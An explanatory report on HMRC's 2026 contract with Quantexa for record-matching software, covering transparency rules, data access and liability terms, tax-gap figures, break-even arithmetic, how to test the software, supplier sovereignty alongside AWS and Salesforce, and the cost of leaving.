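The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a standard government form on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Central government departments must complete it for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. The completed form covers what the tool does, which data it uses, how people review its results and what risks the department has considered. The requirement is government policy, not an Act of Parliament, and departments can leave out information that would help criminals.

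A system that ranks taxpayers by risk would clearly fall within the standard. Software that only joins records arguably does too, because the links can determine whom HMRC investigates, though HMRC might disagree. HMRC must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in ways likely to create a high risk for people. Matching the records of most of the country's taxpayers would almost certainly meet that test, although the law does not require HMRC to publish the assessment. Neither Quantexa's announcement of the award nor Salesforce's later one mentions either document.

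HMRC can publish useful information without revealing how to evade its checks. It released its agreement with the Home Office on travel data after removing passages it considered likely to help criminals. In March 2026 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for Parliament, said the government was not doing enough to assure the public that it was using data analytics appropriately against fraud.

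A tribunal had already ruled against HMRC's secrecy about AI in August 2025. City AM's *Information Commissioner's Office (ICO)* page summarised the ruling too broadly, as a duty on HMRC to disclose AI's involvement in tax decisions. The case concerned a question that Tom Elsbury, a tax adviser, asked in December 2023: whether the staff who check claims for research and development tax relief used generative AI. The wording of HMRC's letters had led some advisers to suspect that they did.

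HMRC first replied that it held relevant information but would not release it. It then refused to confirm or deny that it held any, arguing that an answer could help people make fraudulent claims. The Information Commissioner accepted this argument, but the First-tier Tribunal did not. The tribunal found too little evidence that an answer would help fraudsters, and it thought HMRC's silence would make taxpayers suspect unauthorised use of AI and damage their trust. It also objected to HMRC's attempt to withdraw an admission it had already made.

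The tribunal ordered HMRC to state whether it held the information. HMRC could then release it or give a legal reason for withholding it, so the order did not guarantee that Elsbury would learn how any AI worked. First-tier decisions do not bind other tribunals, but someone asking about Quantexa's risk scores could cite the tribunal's reasoning. HMRC would have a stronger case for withholding the rules and thresholds than for refusing to confirm that the scores exist.

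### Who can see taxpayers' data

"I don't have access to their data," Marria told City AM. He said the software runs in HMRC's own secure environment and HMRC remains the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and carries the main legal responsibility for it. According to Engadget, Marria also promised that Quantexa would never take data out of that environment.

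The 2024 specification gave security-cleared Quantexa engineers access to real taxpayer records inside HMRC's environment. That and his statement can both be true if the company keeps no copy and its chief executive cannot log in, while a small number of its engineers can see records on HMRC's computers. Crowe reports that staff who work on the HMRC systems will be kept separate from the rest of Quantexa, which fits this explanation.

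An engineer investigating why the software merged two Katherine Doyles has to look at both women's records, so it would be more accurate to promise that Quantexa does not hold the data than that it cannot see it. Having engineers work inside HMRC's environment makes the data harder to copy and their actions easier to log, but HMRC still has to trust them.

Criminal law supports that trust. Under the Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005, anyone acting on HMRC's behalf must keep taxpayers' information confidential, and wrongly disclosing information that identifies a taxpayer is punishable by up to two years in prison. The 2024 contract also included the government's standard schedule on processing personal data, which allows a supplier to transfer the data overseas only with HMRC's written consent. The contract named no key subcontractors, so Quantexa did not plan to pass major parts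 of the work to another company.

HMRC and Quantexa capped the company's total liability for data protection failures at £5 million. That was two and a half times the value of the contract, but only about 12p for each of HMRC's 40 million individual customers. The ICO fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million after a cyber attack exposed the information of 6.6 million people, City AM reported. The comparison suggests that £5 million might not cover a large breach, although a fine is different from a claim by a customer.

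Quantexa may have been liable for more than the cap. A special term added breaches of confidentiality to the contract's list of unlimited liabilities. If an engineer leaked taxpayers' records, HMRC could argue that the leak was a breach of confidentiality as well as a data protection failure, and claim more than £5 million. Quantexa would presumably argue that the specific cap applied.

The parties also deleted two standard clauses on backing up government data and restoring it after a loss. That makes sense if HMRC held all the data itself, so it modestly supports Marria's account.

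The 2026 terms may differ on all these points. The new contract has a wider scope and includes continuing support, so Quantexa's engineers may need access to more kinds of record, and for years instead of mainly during installation. A £5 million cap would be less than 3% of the new contract's value, so HMRC would have had good reason to negotiate a higher one.

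## The June 2026 tax gap figures and what the contract could recover

Press reports of the Quantexa award in May 2026 gave the UK's tax gap as £46.8 billion, HMRC's estimate for 2023-24. On 23 June HMRC raised that estimate to £52.8 billion and put the gap for 2024-25 at £59.2 billion, or 6.4% of the tax due. Recovering a tiny share of the 2024-25 gap would cover the contract's cost of about £17.5 million a year. Whether the contract pays for itself depends on which parts of the gap HMRC can reduce by joining records, and on how much of the money it would have collected anyway.

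### How HMRC estimates the gap

The largest part of the gap is Corporation Tax that small businesses fail to pay. HMRC puts it at £17.3 billion, or 44.6% of what they owe. To estimate it, HMRC officers audit about 330 randomly chosen company returns each year. Statisticians then multiply the extra tax the officers find to allow for what audits miss, as HMRC's *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020) explains. They scale up the result to all small companies, about two million of which have to file returns. This gives a gross gap of £17.1 billion for 2024-25. Subtracting the £0.2 billion that compliance work brought in, and adding £0.4 billion for tax that companies owed but did not pay, gives £17.3 billion.

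HMRC does not yet have results from the random audits for 2023-24 and 2024-25, so it assumed that small companies underpaid by about the same percentage as in 2022-23 and applied that percentage to their growing tax bills. The £1.2 billion increase in the latest year therefore reflects larger tax bills and is not evidence that companies became less compliant.

The same practice led to much of the June revision. In its 2025 edition, HMRC had projected the 2022-23 figure from the year before. The audits for 2022-23 then showed more unpaid tax than HMRC had assumed, which raised the estimates for later years too. New data on consumer spending also changed the VAT estimate. HMRC has revised the overall gap for 2022-23 twice, from 4.8% to 5.7% and then to 6.6%. TaxWatch's *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026), from a think tank that studies tax administration, points out that the revisions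 nearly always go up, so £59.2 billion may prove too low.

Part of the long-term rise may come from better measurement. Between 2018-19 and 2022-23, the share of small companies that under-declared their tax rose from 20% to 55%. HMRC believes it missed many errors before 2019-20 because officers checked and recorded them less thoroughly, and it cannot separate this effect from a real change in behaviour. The tax lawyer Dan Neidle doubts that measurement explains the whole rise. In *Cash is our preferred method of payment* (2026), he notes that the increase continued for two years after the change in data collection. Sole traders' returns also got worse, while those of people without businesses did not.

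With only 330 audits, a few unusual cases can move the estimate by billions. The 95% confidence interval for small companies' Corporation Tax runs from £10.9 billion to £28.3 billion, and it covers only sampling error. TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* (2026) cites a comparison in which Canada used 4,500 audits for its equivalent estimate. If returns vary as much in both countries, a sample of that size would make the UK's interval just over a quarter as wide. HMRC now rates 35% of the total gap as having "high" uncertainty, up from 8% a year earlier, and another 14% as "very high", with no part rated lower than "medium".

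### Which parts joined records could reduce

HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) gives the shares for carelessness, error and evasion. *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026), from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' professional body, gives a combined share of 26% for evasion, criminal attacks and the hidden economy. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction. All the figures depend partly on HMRC's judgement about why people underpaid.

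| Behaviour | Share of the 2024-25 gap | Approximate amount | Most plausible use of joined records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to take reasonable care | 35% | £20.7 billion | Comparing returns across taxes and among one adviser's clients |
| Error | 16% | £9.5 billion | The same comparisons, followed by a prompt to the taxpayer |
| Evasion | 12% | £7.1 billion | Linking returns to card sales and bank accounts |
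| Criminal attacks and the hidden economy | 14% | £8.3 billion | Finding networks of false claims and businesses that file no returns |
| Legal interpretation, non-payment and avoidance | 23% | £13.6 billion | Linking new companies to failed ones with the same directors |

Small businesses account for 62% of the gap, or £36.7 billion, and about half of that is Corporation Tax. Compliance work recovered £0.2 billion from small companies in 2024-25, about 1% of their gross gap. For large companies, HMRC projects £2.7 billion, or 55%. Each of the 2,000 or so largest businesses has its own HMRC compliance manager who already knows how the business is structured, so matching software would add little there. HMRC can't do the same for two million small companies, so automatic comparison could help most with those.

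Some of the missing tax should be easy to find once HMRC joins its records. Neidle quotes someone at a firm that files company tax returns, who found that a significant number of new customers had told HMRC for years that they were dormant when they were trading. If Katherine Doyle turned her bakery into Harbour Bakes Ltd, and the company claimed to be dormant while still filing VAT returns, HMRC could detect this by comparing the two records. But many of the smallest companies have no VAT registration or payroll, so HMRC would need other evidence, such as card sales. Mondaq's *The Autumn Budget 2025* reports that the government expects over £1 billion in 2030-31 from better data on card sales and interest, together with more debt collection. A card company may know the bakery only by its trading name and bank account, so HMRC would have to match the card data to the company before using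 it.

According to KPMG, HMRC sees two main risks among small companies: under-reported income or inflated expenses, and error and evasion in dealings between a company and its owners. Matching records could help HMRC detect the second. For example, the company's accounts might show that it paid Katherine £40,000 in dividends, while her own return shows £12,000. HMRC has recently consulted on how companies should report such payments, which suggests that it does not always have the figures to compare. Matching would also miss any cash takings that she left out of every return.

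HMRC may be able to reduce carelessness and error most efficiently by working through tax advisers. TaxWatch reports that 68% of businesses file through an agent, so professionals must have prepared many of the incorrect returns. Network analysis could group returns by adviser and pick out one whose clients all claim the same unlikely expense. HMRC could then correct hundreds of returns by dealing with one firm. Advisers who deal with HMRC for clients have had to register since May 2026, which should make them easier to identify. It is unclear how much tax this could recover, because HMRC does not know exactly what it is counting as carelessness. Ronan McDonald, a deputy director at HMRC, called it a "fuzzy gray area" in Bloomberg Tax's *UK Small Firms Entering Formal Economy Vulnerable to Tax Errors* (2026).

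Data matching is well suited to finding evasion through foreign accounts, since banks abroad may record names and addresses differently. In 2025-26 HMRC received details of over 11 million accounts from 104 jurisdictions. Yet such exchanges have produced only £1.13 billion of compliance yield since 2016-17, or a little over £110 million a year. Better matching might raise that, but the yield so far suggests that even a very large dataset may not recover much tax.

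Network analysis is best suited to organised fraud. Criminals account for 8% of the tax gap, about £4.7 billion, but the recoverable amount may be smaller. HMRC estimates that fraudulent PAYE repayments cost it £8 million in 2025-26, on top of the £46 million it lost on VAT. Other crimes, such as tobacco smuggling, leave fewer tax records to link.

Matching records could help HMRC prevent some non-payment. In "phoenixism", directors let a company fail with its tax unpaid and carry on the same business through a new one. HMRC estimates that this cost £750 million in 2023-24. If the software linked the new company to the old one through its directors and address, HMRC could demand a deposit before another debt built up. HMRC protected £255 million through such demands in 2025-26. Even perfect record matching would not resolve disagreements about what the law means.

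### The break-even sum

To cover its annual price of £17.5 million, the contract would have to bring in an extra 0.03% of the £59.2 billion that HMRC estimates is missing, or about £1 in every £3,400. On the less favourable reading of the contract, at £21.9 million a year, it would have to bring in 0.04%.

This sum leaves out the cost of acting on what the software finds. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) cite average US costs of $564 (about £410 at early 2026 exchange rates) for an audit by letter and $6,418 (about £4,700) for one done face to face. HMRC's costs may differ, but the US figures give a rough idea of scale.

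Suppose the software leads HMRC to write to 20,000 taxpayers, and half of them turn out to owe an average of £5,000. HMRC could announce that the system had found £50 million. The gain would be much smaller:

| Step in the illustration | Amount left |
|---|---|
| Tax assessed | £50.0 million |
| After removing 10% that HMRC never collects | £45.0 million |
| After removing 40% that HMRC would have found through other checks | £27.0 million |
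| After paying for 20,000 audits by letter | £18.8 million |
| After paying for one year of the contract | £1.3 million |

HMRC's own computers and engineers could easily cost more than the remaining £1.3 million. If officers had to visit all 20,000 taxpayers, the visits alone would cost £94 million, nearly twice the tax assessed. The 10% for uncollected tax follows HMRC's *Definitions for metrics used in the performance report* (2026), which describes a reduction of that size in some circumstances, such as to allow for insolvent businesses. The 40% for tax HMRC would have found anyway is a guess, and it affects the result more than any other number in the table. If the true figure were only 10%, the final gain would be about £14.8 million. At 60%, the contract would lose about £7.7 million that year.

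HMRC could spend the money on compliance staff instead. It reports £22 of yield for every £1 it spent on its compliance workforce in 2025-26. At that rate, £17.5 million spent on officers would produce £385 million, or 0.65% of the tax gap. That is a much harder test for the software than 0.03%, but it is probably too hard, because the £22 is an average and extra officers would work on less promising cases than the ones HMRC already pursues. Yield also includes estimates of future behaviour, which the table leaves out. The software would look considerably better if the people who received letters filed correct returns for several years afterwards.

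The contract still has a good chance of paying for itself. Better matching would bring in £17.5 million if it added only about 0.2% to the £10 billion that HMRC credits to AI and analytics in 2025-26. The 0.03% figure is useful for showing how little the software has to achieve, but it doesn't predict the results.

### The £10 billion target and the staff to meet it

HMRC expects measures announced since the Autumn Budget of 2024 to raise another £10 billion a year by 2029-30. The £175 million price of the Quantexa contract is less than 2% of one year's expected revenue from those measures, but HMRC does not appear to have published how much of that revenue it expects the software to bring in. According to Eastern Eye's *UK billionaires face closer tax scrutiny as HMRC targets £500m in extra*, at least £500 million is to come from wealthy taxpayers, partly by using analytics and AI to find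 risks earlier. Linking records should help with this, because wealthy people's affairs often involve several companies and countries. The 2026 Budget added a package to close the tax gap and modernise the tax system, which Legal 500's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) says should raise close to £8 billion, probably over several years.

Ellen Milner, director of public policy at the Chartered Institute of Taxation, a professional body for tax advisers, called a £10 billion reduction in the gap "very optimistic" in Tax Adviser's *Tax gap up* (2026). She also questioned how far HMRC could rely on such uncertain figures when deciding what to do. Her doubts are reasonable, but raising an extra £10 billion is easier than shrinking the gap by £10 billion. If the tax due grew by 4% a year until 2029-30 and 6.4% of it still went unpaid, the gap would reach £72 billion. Collecting another £10 billion would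 cut it to £62 billion, which is a smaller share of the tax due than today's gap but a larger sum.

HMRC recorded £50.2 billion of compliance yield in 2025-26, against a target of £50.4 billion, and attributed the shortfall mainly to changes in international tax rules. HMRC (2026) reports £8.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026-27, towards a target of £50.9 billion for the year. This is less than a quarter of the target, presumably because HMRC counts most of the yield from closing loopholes and other preventive work later in the year. Those activities made up over 40% of yield in 2025-26 but only £0.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026-27, none of it from closing loopholes.

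A shortage of trained officers may limit the software's results more than the quality of its matches does. The government is paying for 5,500 additional compliance staff by 2030, and over 2,100 had joined by March 2026. But HMRC carried out 10,000 fewer compliance checks in 2025-26 than the year before, and its yield for each £1 spent on compliance staff fell slightly from the £23.10 reported in Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Compliance Team Reports Increased Tax Collection Efficiency* (2026). Both figures may improve once new recruits are trained, which often takes experienced officers off cases. Until then, the software will help most if it replaces poor cases with better ones, because HMRC has few spare officers to work through a longer list.

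### How HMRC could tell whether the software works

The tax gap will not show whether the contract succeeded. If the software brought in £500 million a year, nearly 29 times its annual price, the gap would fall by about 0.05 percentage points, which could disappear when HMRC rounds its estimate to one decimal place. The June revision changed the 2023-24 estimate by 0.7 points, or £6 billion, which is about 34 times the value of the whole contract.

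The measured tax gap could grow if the contract succeeds. If officers used joined records in the random audits, they would find errors that earlier audits had missed, and HMRC would scale those errors up to the whole country. HMRC would have to lower its multiplier for undetected errors to compensate. Something similar may already have happened after 2019-20.

Compliance yield is more closely related to what the software does, but it does not show what would have happened without it. Nor does the £10 billion for AI and analytics, which counts tax from interventions that the tools "directly enabled". Other published rates of return do not isolate the effect of software either. HMRC's annual report cites the National Audit Office's conclusion in February 2026 that HMRC's work on large businesses offers good value, and puts the return at £95 for every £1. Those businesses have dedicated managers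 and very large tax bills, so the figure is little guide to the return from matching a bakery's records.

HMRC could run a cheap first test of the software using the random audits it already carries out. It would apply the software to the 330 audited companies without the audit results, then compare the software's flags with what the officers found. About 55% of returns are wrong, so flagging 100 companies at random would produce about 55 correct flags. If 75 of the software's 100 flags were correct, that would be strong evidence that it could pick out incorrect returns. The sample would be too small to estimate how much money the flags were worth.

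HMRC would need to run an experiment to measure how much extra tax the contract recovers. It could draw up one list of cases using its existing methods and another using joined records, then remove the cases that appear on both, since it would have found those anyway. It would then assign a random selection of the remaining cases from each list to the same group of officers and track each case until the tax was paid.

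The fairest comparison is tax collected per officer hour, because HMRC is short of officers' time. Suppose cases from the existing list take 12 hours and bring in £7,200 each, while cases from the new list take eight hours and bring in £5,600. The new cases bring in £700 an hour instead of £600, even though each is worth less. At an extra £100 an hour, officers would need to spend 175,000 hours a year on such cases to cover the contract's price. That is the work of about 110 people, a small part of HMRC's compliance staff.

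HMRC should also record how many honest taxpayers each list led it to contact, and whether people filed better returns afterwards. For repayment fraud, where it could not pay suspicious claims just to see what happened, it could check a small random sample of the claims neither method had flagged, to estimate how much fraud both were missing.

HMRC would need to keep a record of each version of the software it tested, because the results would mean little if nobody knew which version had produced them. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the US tax authority had piloted an AI method of choosing taxpayers for audit without documenting its key components and technical specifications.

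Neidle argues that HMRC should carry out thousands of random audits to find out why small companies underpay. The same audits would provide a much larger sample for testing the software. If each cost as much as a face-to-face audit in the United States, 3,000 audits would cost about £14 million, less than one year of the Quantexa contract. HMRC would recover some of that from the errors it found.

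## The claim of sovereignty and the American suppliers involved

Quantexa announced the HMRC award as a way to enable "sovereign, governed AI at national scale", but it did not define "sovereign". The word has at least four meanings in this debate, and a contract can meet one without meeting the others:

- The supplier is British.
- The data stay in the UK.
- British organisations control the infrastructure on which the system runs.
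- The government can change supplier without excessive cost or disruption.

Quantexa is a British company, and its 2024 contract required taxpayers' data to stay in the UK unless HMRC agreed otherwise. The claim of sovereignty is much weaker for the infrastructure, which is largely American, and for HMRC's freedom to leave.

### The case for a British supplier

Much of the enthusiasm for the award comes from opposition to Palantir, the American data analytics company co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel. Palantir's software joins records from separate systems so that staff can search them together, which is close to what Quantexa does for HMRC. The Next Web called the contract "the opposite of a Palantir deal", because Quantexa is British and the data stay inside HMRC's environment.

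The dispute centres on the NHS Federated Data Platform, a contract worth up to £330 million that the previous Conservative government awarded to Palantir. Patient groups and Labour MPs objected when NHS England later gave Palantir's contractors broader access to identifiable patient data.

People who want the government to buy British argue that a department that hands its data management to a foreign company loses the skills to do the work itself, and then cannot leave the supplier. The Labour MP Clive Lewis said the state was in "the early stages of addiction to Palantir". *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision* (2026), an opinion article in Civil Service World, argues that the UK cannot become a sovereign digital state without domestic capability. Another argument for buying British is that a large government contract gives a British company the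 income and reputation to compete abroad.

Ministers have supported this view. Patrick Vallance, as science minister, said that future government deals would put more emphasis on British technology companies. In 2025 the government set up a Sovereign AI Unit with £500 million to support British AI firms. Pressure grew in autumn 2026, when Labour members at their party conference called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to end the Palantir contracts. The Financial Times reported that the government was looking for British alternatives, including companies that could take over the NHS platform.

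The UK government has probably paid Palantir about £620 million so far, much less than the £900 million The Next Web reported in a headline. Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, an investigation for the news site The Nerve, counted £992 million of Palantir contracts since 2014. The government has not yet paid about £372 million of this, and would pay all of it only if the NHS contract and a £240.6 million Ministry of Defence contract both ran to their full value. The remaining £620 million is still several times the maximum value of the Quantexa contract.

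### Why nationality may matter less

Vishal Marria, Quantexa's chief executive, argued in City AM's *Quantexa boss* that HMRC should choose a partnership that gives it control of its data. He denied that the choice was between American technology and everyone else's.

Palantir also promises its customers control and says it processes data on their instructions. Contract terms are better evidence of control than such promises. According to Colbert, the NHS contract has a break clause that the government could use in 2027. HMRC does not appear to have said publicly whether its Quantexa contract has one, and the initial term runs to March 2034. If it has none, HMRC could find it harder to leave its British supplier than the NHS would to leave its American one.

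A department that considers only British companies has fewer bids to compare and may pay more for worse software. If an American company had offered equally good matching for 20% less, HMRC would be paying about £3.5 million a year extra for a British supplier. That might be worthwhile if it kept useful skills in the country, but HMRC has not published any rival bids, so it is unclear whether it faced this choice.

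Trade law also limits how far the government can favour British companies. Under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, the UK must generally treat American bidders for large contracts at least as favourably as British ones, with an exception for national security. Ministers therefore usually can't exclude a company just because it is American. They can still help British companies to bid, and can split large contracts into parts that smaller firms can manage.

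There is little evidence that HMRC chose Quantexa because it is British. The Next Web described the decision as deliberate, but the award notice does not give nationality as a reason. A simpler explanation is that HMRC was already using the software. HMRC also chose American companies for two much larger technology contracts in the same year.

### Quantexa's owners

Quantexa has its headquarters in London, but much of its funding comes from abroad. The Next Web reported that Quantexa had raised $546 million in total from investors including Warburg Pincus, an American private equity firm, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan in Canada, and the London-based bank HSBC. In its latest reported funding round, in March 2025, it raised $175 million at a valuation of $2.6 billion. If the valuation included the new money, the investors in that round bought about 7% of the company.

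Foreign investment affects where some of Quantexa's profits go. It also makes a foreign takeover or an overseas stock market listing more likely, because private equity firms and other investors eventually want to sell their shares. It does not make Quantexa a foreign company, and a minority shareholder has no right to see taxpayers' records.

A foreign company could buy Quantexa during its HMRC contract, which lasts at least eight years. Google bought DeepMind, another London AI company, in 2014, less than four years after it was founded. Ministers could block a sale under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 if they decided it threatened national security. HMRC might also have negotiated a right to end the contract if Quantexa was sold, but it does not appear to have published the 2026 terms.

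### Data in the UK and American law

The claim that taxpayers' data will stay in the UK has better support. Under the 2024 contract, HMRC could end the agreement if personal data was transferred abroad without authorisation. Quantexa's staff on the project had to be in the UK and hold security clearance. The security schedule also required the company to be able to tell HMRC where it might store or process government data, and which countries' laws would apply to that data. Marria's promise that data will not leave HMRC's environment suggests that the 2026 contract has similar rules.

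Data kept in the UK can still be subject to foreign law. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if it keeps the data abroad. Quantexa is British, but that offers little protection if an American company runs the computers that host its software.

Suppose a US court ordered an American cloud company to produce Katherine Doyle's tax record. If HMRC had encrypted the record and alone held the key, the company could supply only unreadable data. Encryption gives less protection when the company also runs the software HMRC staff use to view the record, because that software has to work with readable data.

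American authorities would rarely have a reason to seek a British baker's tax return this way, and they can already request tax information from HMRC under treaties. For most taxpayers, the more realistic risks are that an American supplier raises its prices, withdraws a product or has a long outage.

### Amazon and the Fujitsu data centres

In March 2026 HMRC awarded Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, a £473 million contract to move applications out of three data centres run by Fujitsu. AWS was the only bidder, according to The Stack. HMRC wants to finish the move and retire the old equipment by 2028, when its contract with Fujitsu ends.

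Fujitsu is Japanese, so HMRC is replacing one foreign supplier with another. The move still affects HMRC's independence, because it will share AWS's computers and tools with other customers and have less control over when AWS changes them. HMRC was also in a weak negotiating position because it had only one bidder and a fixed deadline.

The contract may expand to include redesigning applications for the cloud. How HMRC does this will affect how easily it can switch cloud providers later. If HMRC packages an application in standard containers, which hold a program and the components it needs, another cloud company could run it with fairly modest changes. If HMRC rewrites the application around services that only AWS sells, it would have to rewrite it again before moving it.

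The 2026 Quantexa system most likely runs on AWS, although HMRC does not appear to have published where it runs. The strongest clue is the 2024 contract, which lists the software versions that Quantexa recommended for "an AWS hosted platform" that HMRC was responsible for providing and supporting. HMRC is also moving many of its other applications to AWS. Marria's statement that the software runs in HMRC's own environment is compatible with the use of AWS, because HMRC can control who uses its part of AWS while Amazon owns the physical computers.

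Quantexa's software does not seem to depend heavily on AWS. The 2024 list includes AWS services for processing, searching and storing data, but also alternatives that other companies can run, such as Elasticsearch in place of Amazon's OpenSearch for searching. HMRC could therefore probably switch cloud providers and keep Quantexa, although moving and retesting such a large system would be expensive.

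### The Salesforce contract

HMRC will depend on Salesforce, an American software company, for more of its daily work with taxpayers. The Central Customer Registry, which receives the records that Quantexa's software joins, already runs on Salesforce. On 8 September 2026 HMRC awarded Salesforce a contract for a customer relationship management system, which will bring together taxpayers' calls, messages and cases.

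Press reports put the contract at 15 years, but the copy of the award notice in Stotles' *HMRC Customer Relationship Management* (2026) gives ten, ending on 28 September 2036. Both can be right, because the earlier tender notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, describes an initial ten years with optional extensions to a total of 15. HMRC alone decides whether to extend, so it has committed itself to ten years at most.

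The tender notice estimates the value at £2 billion before VAT, or £2.4 billion with it, and gives the length as 15 years. The £2 billion therefore probably includes the extensions, which makes the average about £133 million a year. HMRC had estimated £1 billion for a contract of the same length in an earlier notice, before a consultation with suppliers that closed in May 2025. The notices do not explain why the estimate doubled. HMRC may have added functions or users, or learned from suppliers that its first figure was too low.

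| Supplier | Home country | What it provides to HMRC | Size of contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantexa | UK | Matching software and support | £175 million |
| Amazon Web Services | US | Moving applications to its cloud | £473 million |
| Salesforce | US | Customer system and AI agents | Up to £2 billion |
| Microsoft | US | Copilot assistant for staff | 29,000 licences, according to Horton |

The Amazon and Salesforce contracts together are worth about 14 times as much as the Quantexa contract. The contracts cover different periods and kinds of work, but the gap is too large for the Quantexa award to show that HMRC is moving away from American technology.

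Most of the AI that HMRC's staff will use is not British either. Under the award notice, Salesforce must use software that it owns or developed itself for the customer system's AI. Salesforce's agents will sort taxpayers' queries, and Microsoft's Copilot will help staff with documents. Quantexa will have an important role in supplying the joined records that these tools may rely on, but this falls far short of a complete British AI system.

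Ingham reported that Salesforce has promised to give 15% of its professional advisory work to small and medium-sized UK businesses. This would keep some of the money and expertise in Britain but would not change who controls the software.

The government has a list of 36 "strategic suppliers", including AWS and Microsoft, and appoints an official to oversee its dealings with each. Palantir is not on the list, although NHS spending on its data platform reached £198.4 million in the first two years. The Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley has asked the Public Accounts Committee to investigate. Central oversight may help the government negotiate, but it does not give HMRC an alternative supplier.

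### Which contract covers the risk scores

Salesforce announced in October that Quantexa's tools would give HMRC's caseworkers real-time risk scores. The published documents do not show whether HMRC will pay for this under its £175 million contract with Quantexa or through Salesforce.

The customer system's award notice gives some reason to think that Salesforce will supply the scores. The notice separates core functions, which Salesforce must provide itself, from additional ones, which Salesforce can buy from another company. The additional functions include fraud, data integration and "non-compliance management", and Quantexa's role fits all three.

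By contrast, the entity resolution notice held by Stotles does not mention risk scores. In May, Marria compared his company's work for HMRC to putting a puzzle together and said HMRC could then "apply the analytics". This suggests HMRC bought the matching first and expected the scoring to come from elsewhere.

HMRC's unrestricted licence may already let it use Quantexa's software with Salesforce, and the 2024 contract included work to connect the two. Most likely, the £175 million contract covers the matching and the Salesforce contract covers at least some of the fraud tools.

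The answer affects HMRC's independence as well as its budget. If Quantexa supplies the scores as Salesforce's subcontractor, HMRC would have to go through an American company to change or challenge part of its British fraud detection. It could also lose the scores if it left Salesforce, even with its own Quantexa contract still in place.

### The cost of leaving Quantexa

Under the 2024 contract, HMRC owned its data. If HMRC left, Quantexa had to return any data it held, using an agreed open format. Quantexa also had to provide an exit plan within 20 working days of the contract's start, explaining how it would transfer HMRC's configurations, databases and other customised work to HMRC or a new supplier.

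HMRC would not keep the software, because the contract granted no perpetual licence and Quantexa retained all rights in its product, including any improvements it made during the project. HMRC could take its compounds (the combinations of fields that link records), but another company's software probably could not use them without a rebuild.

Leaving early would also have been difficult. The government's standard terms let a department end a contract without giving a reason, but a special term limited that right to Quantexa's installation and support services, so HMRC seems to have had no right to cancel the licence just because it had found something better. This restriction, which mattered little in a two-year contract, would matter much more in an eight-year one.

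Under the exit plan, Quantexa would teach "Quantexa accredited" HMRC engineers how to extract the data and configuration. According to the contract, most of the tools for doing this belong to the underlying cloud service, not to Quantexa's software. To leave Quantexa, HMRC would therefore need skills in its software and, most likely, in AWS.

The hardest part would be checking the replacement's matches. If a new system grouped 1% of HMRC's 97 million unique records differently from the old one, HMRC would have 970,000 disagreements to resolve. If it could settle 90% of them automatically and an official spent five minutes on each of the rest, the work would take about 8,100 hours, or five people working for a year. Checking them all by hand would take about 50 people a year. HMRC would probably also run both systems for a while, and each year of overlap would cost £17.5 million for Quantexa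 alone, at the contract's average annual price.

These costs would help Quantexa negotiate a new contract. If leaving would cost HMRC £40 million, Quantexa could charge up to £40 million more in total than a rival before HMRC would save money by switching. An American supplier would have the same advantage. HMRC could reduce that advantage by keeping its own record of how the matching works, training more than two engineers, and regularly testing another program on a sample of records.

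Splink, the Ministry of Justice's free matching software, would make HMRC less dependent on a supplier, because HMRC could keep using and changing the code without the ministry's permission. But HMRC would then depend on keeping skilled staff.

The 2026 terms may differ from all of these. The contract is larger and longer, so HMRC may have negotiated better rights to leave, fixed prices for the extensions or a break clause. Or Quantexa may have insisted on its usual licence terms.

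### The Insolvency Service contract

Quantexa won another government contract in October 2026, this time with the Insolvency Service, the agency that deals with failed companies and can seek to ban their directors from running others. Quantexa (2026) described a three-year, multi-million-pound agreement to connect data on money laundering, phoenixism and fraud in the Covid loan schemes, but did not give an exact price.

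The company again called its work "sovereign", but here it defined the term more clearly, promising that the agency would keep control. By that definition, an American company could also provide a sovereign system if its customer kept control of the data and the decisions.

The contract followed the creation of a 50-person taskforce to pursue directors who liquidate companies to avoid tax. *Insolvency Service turns to AI in crackdown on rogue directors* (Ingham, 2026) describes this as an £800 million problem. HMRC loses the tax in these cases, and the Insolvency Service investigates the directors' conduct, so both need to know when the same people are behind a failed company and its replacement.

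Using the same software could make it easier for them to compare their findings, but neither can access the other's records without legal permission and an agreed process for sharing taxpayers' information. Their systems may also match the same records differently if they use different compounds or thresholds.

Quantexa now has several government customers, which supports the argument that public contracts can help a British company grow. It also means the government could come to depend on Quantexa for fraud detection, much as critics fear it depends on Palantir.

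### Delivery by December 2026

By early December 2026 the new Quantexa contract was probably about eight months old, and HMRC was most likely already using the software under it. Quantexa's May announcement of the award included no date for adding more taxes and no target for matching accuracy.

The risk scores seem to be at an earlier stage. Salesforce said in mid-October that its system would provide them, which suggests that caseworkers were not yet using them in that system. HMRC had awarded Salesforce the contract only five weeks earlier.

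That contract was already late. HMRC's 2025 notice estimated a start on 2 February 2026, and the later tender notice moved this to 1 May, but HMRC did not award the contract until September. The plan HMRC published in July 2025 began with buying the system and moving Inheritance Tax onto it. If the risk scores depend on the new system, officers dealing with other taxes may have to wait longer for the scores.

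The move to AWS will add to the work. Whenever HMRC moves a system that sends daily updates to Quantexa's software, its engineers will have to reconnect the updates and check that the matches have not changed.
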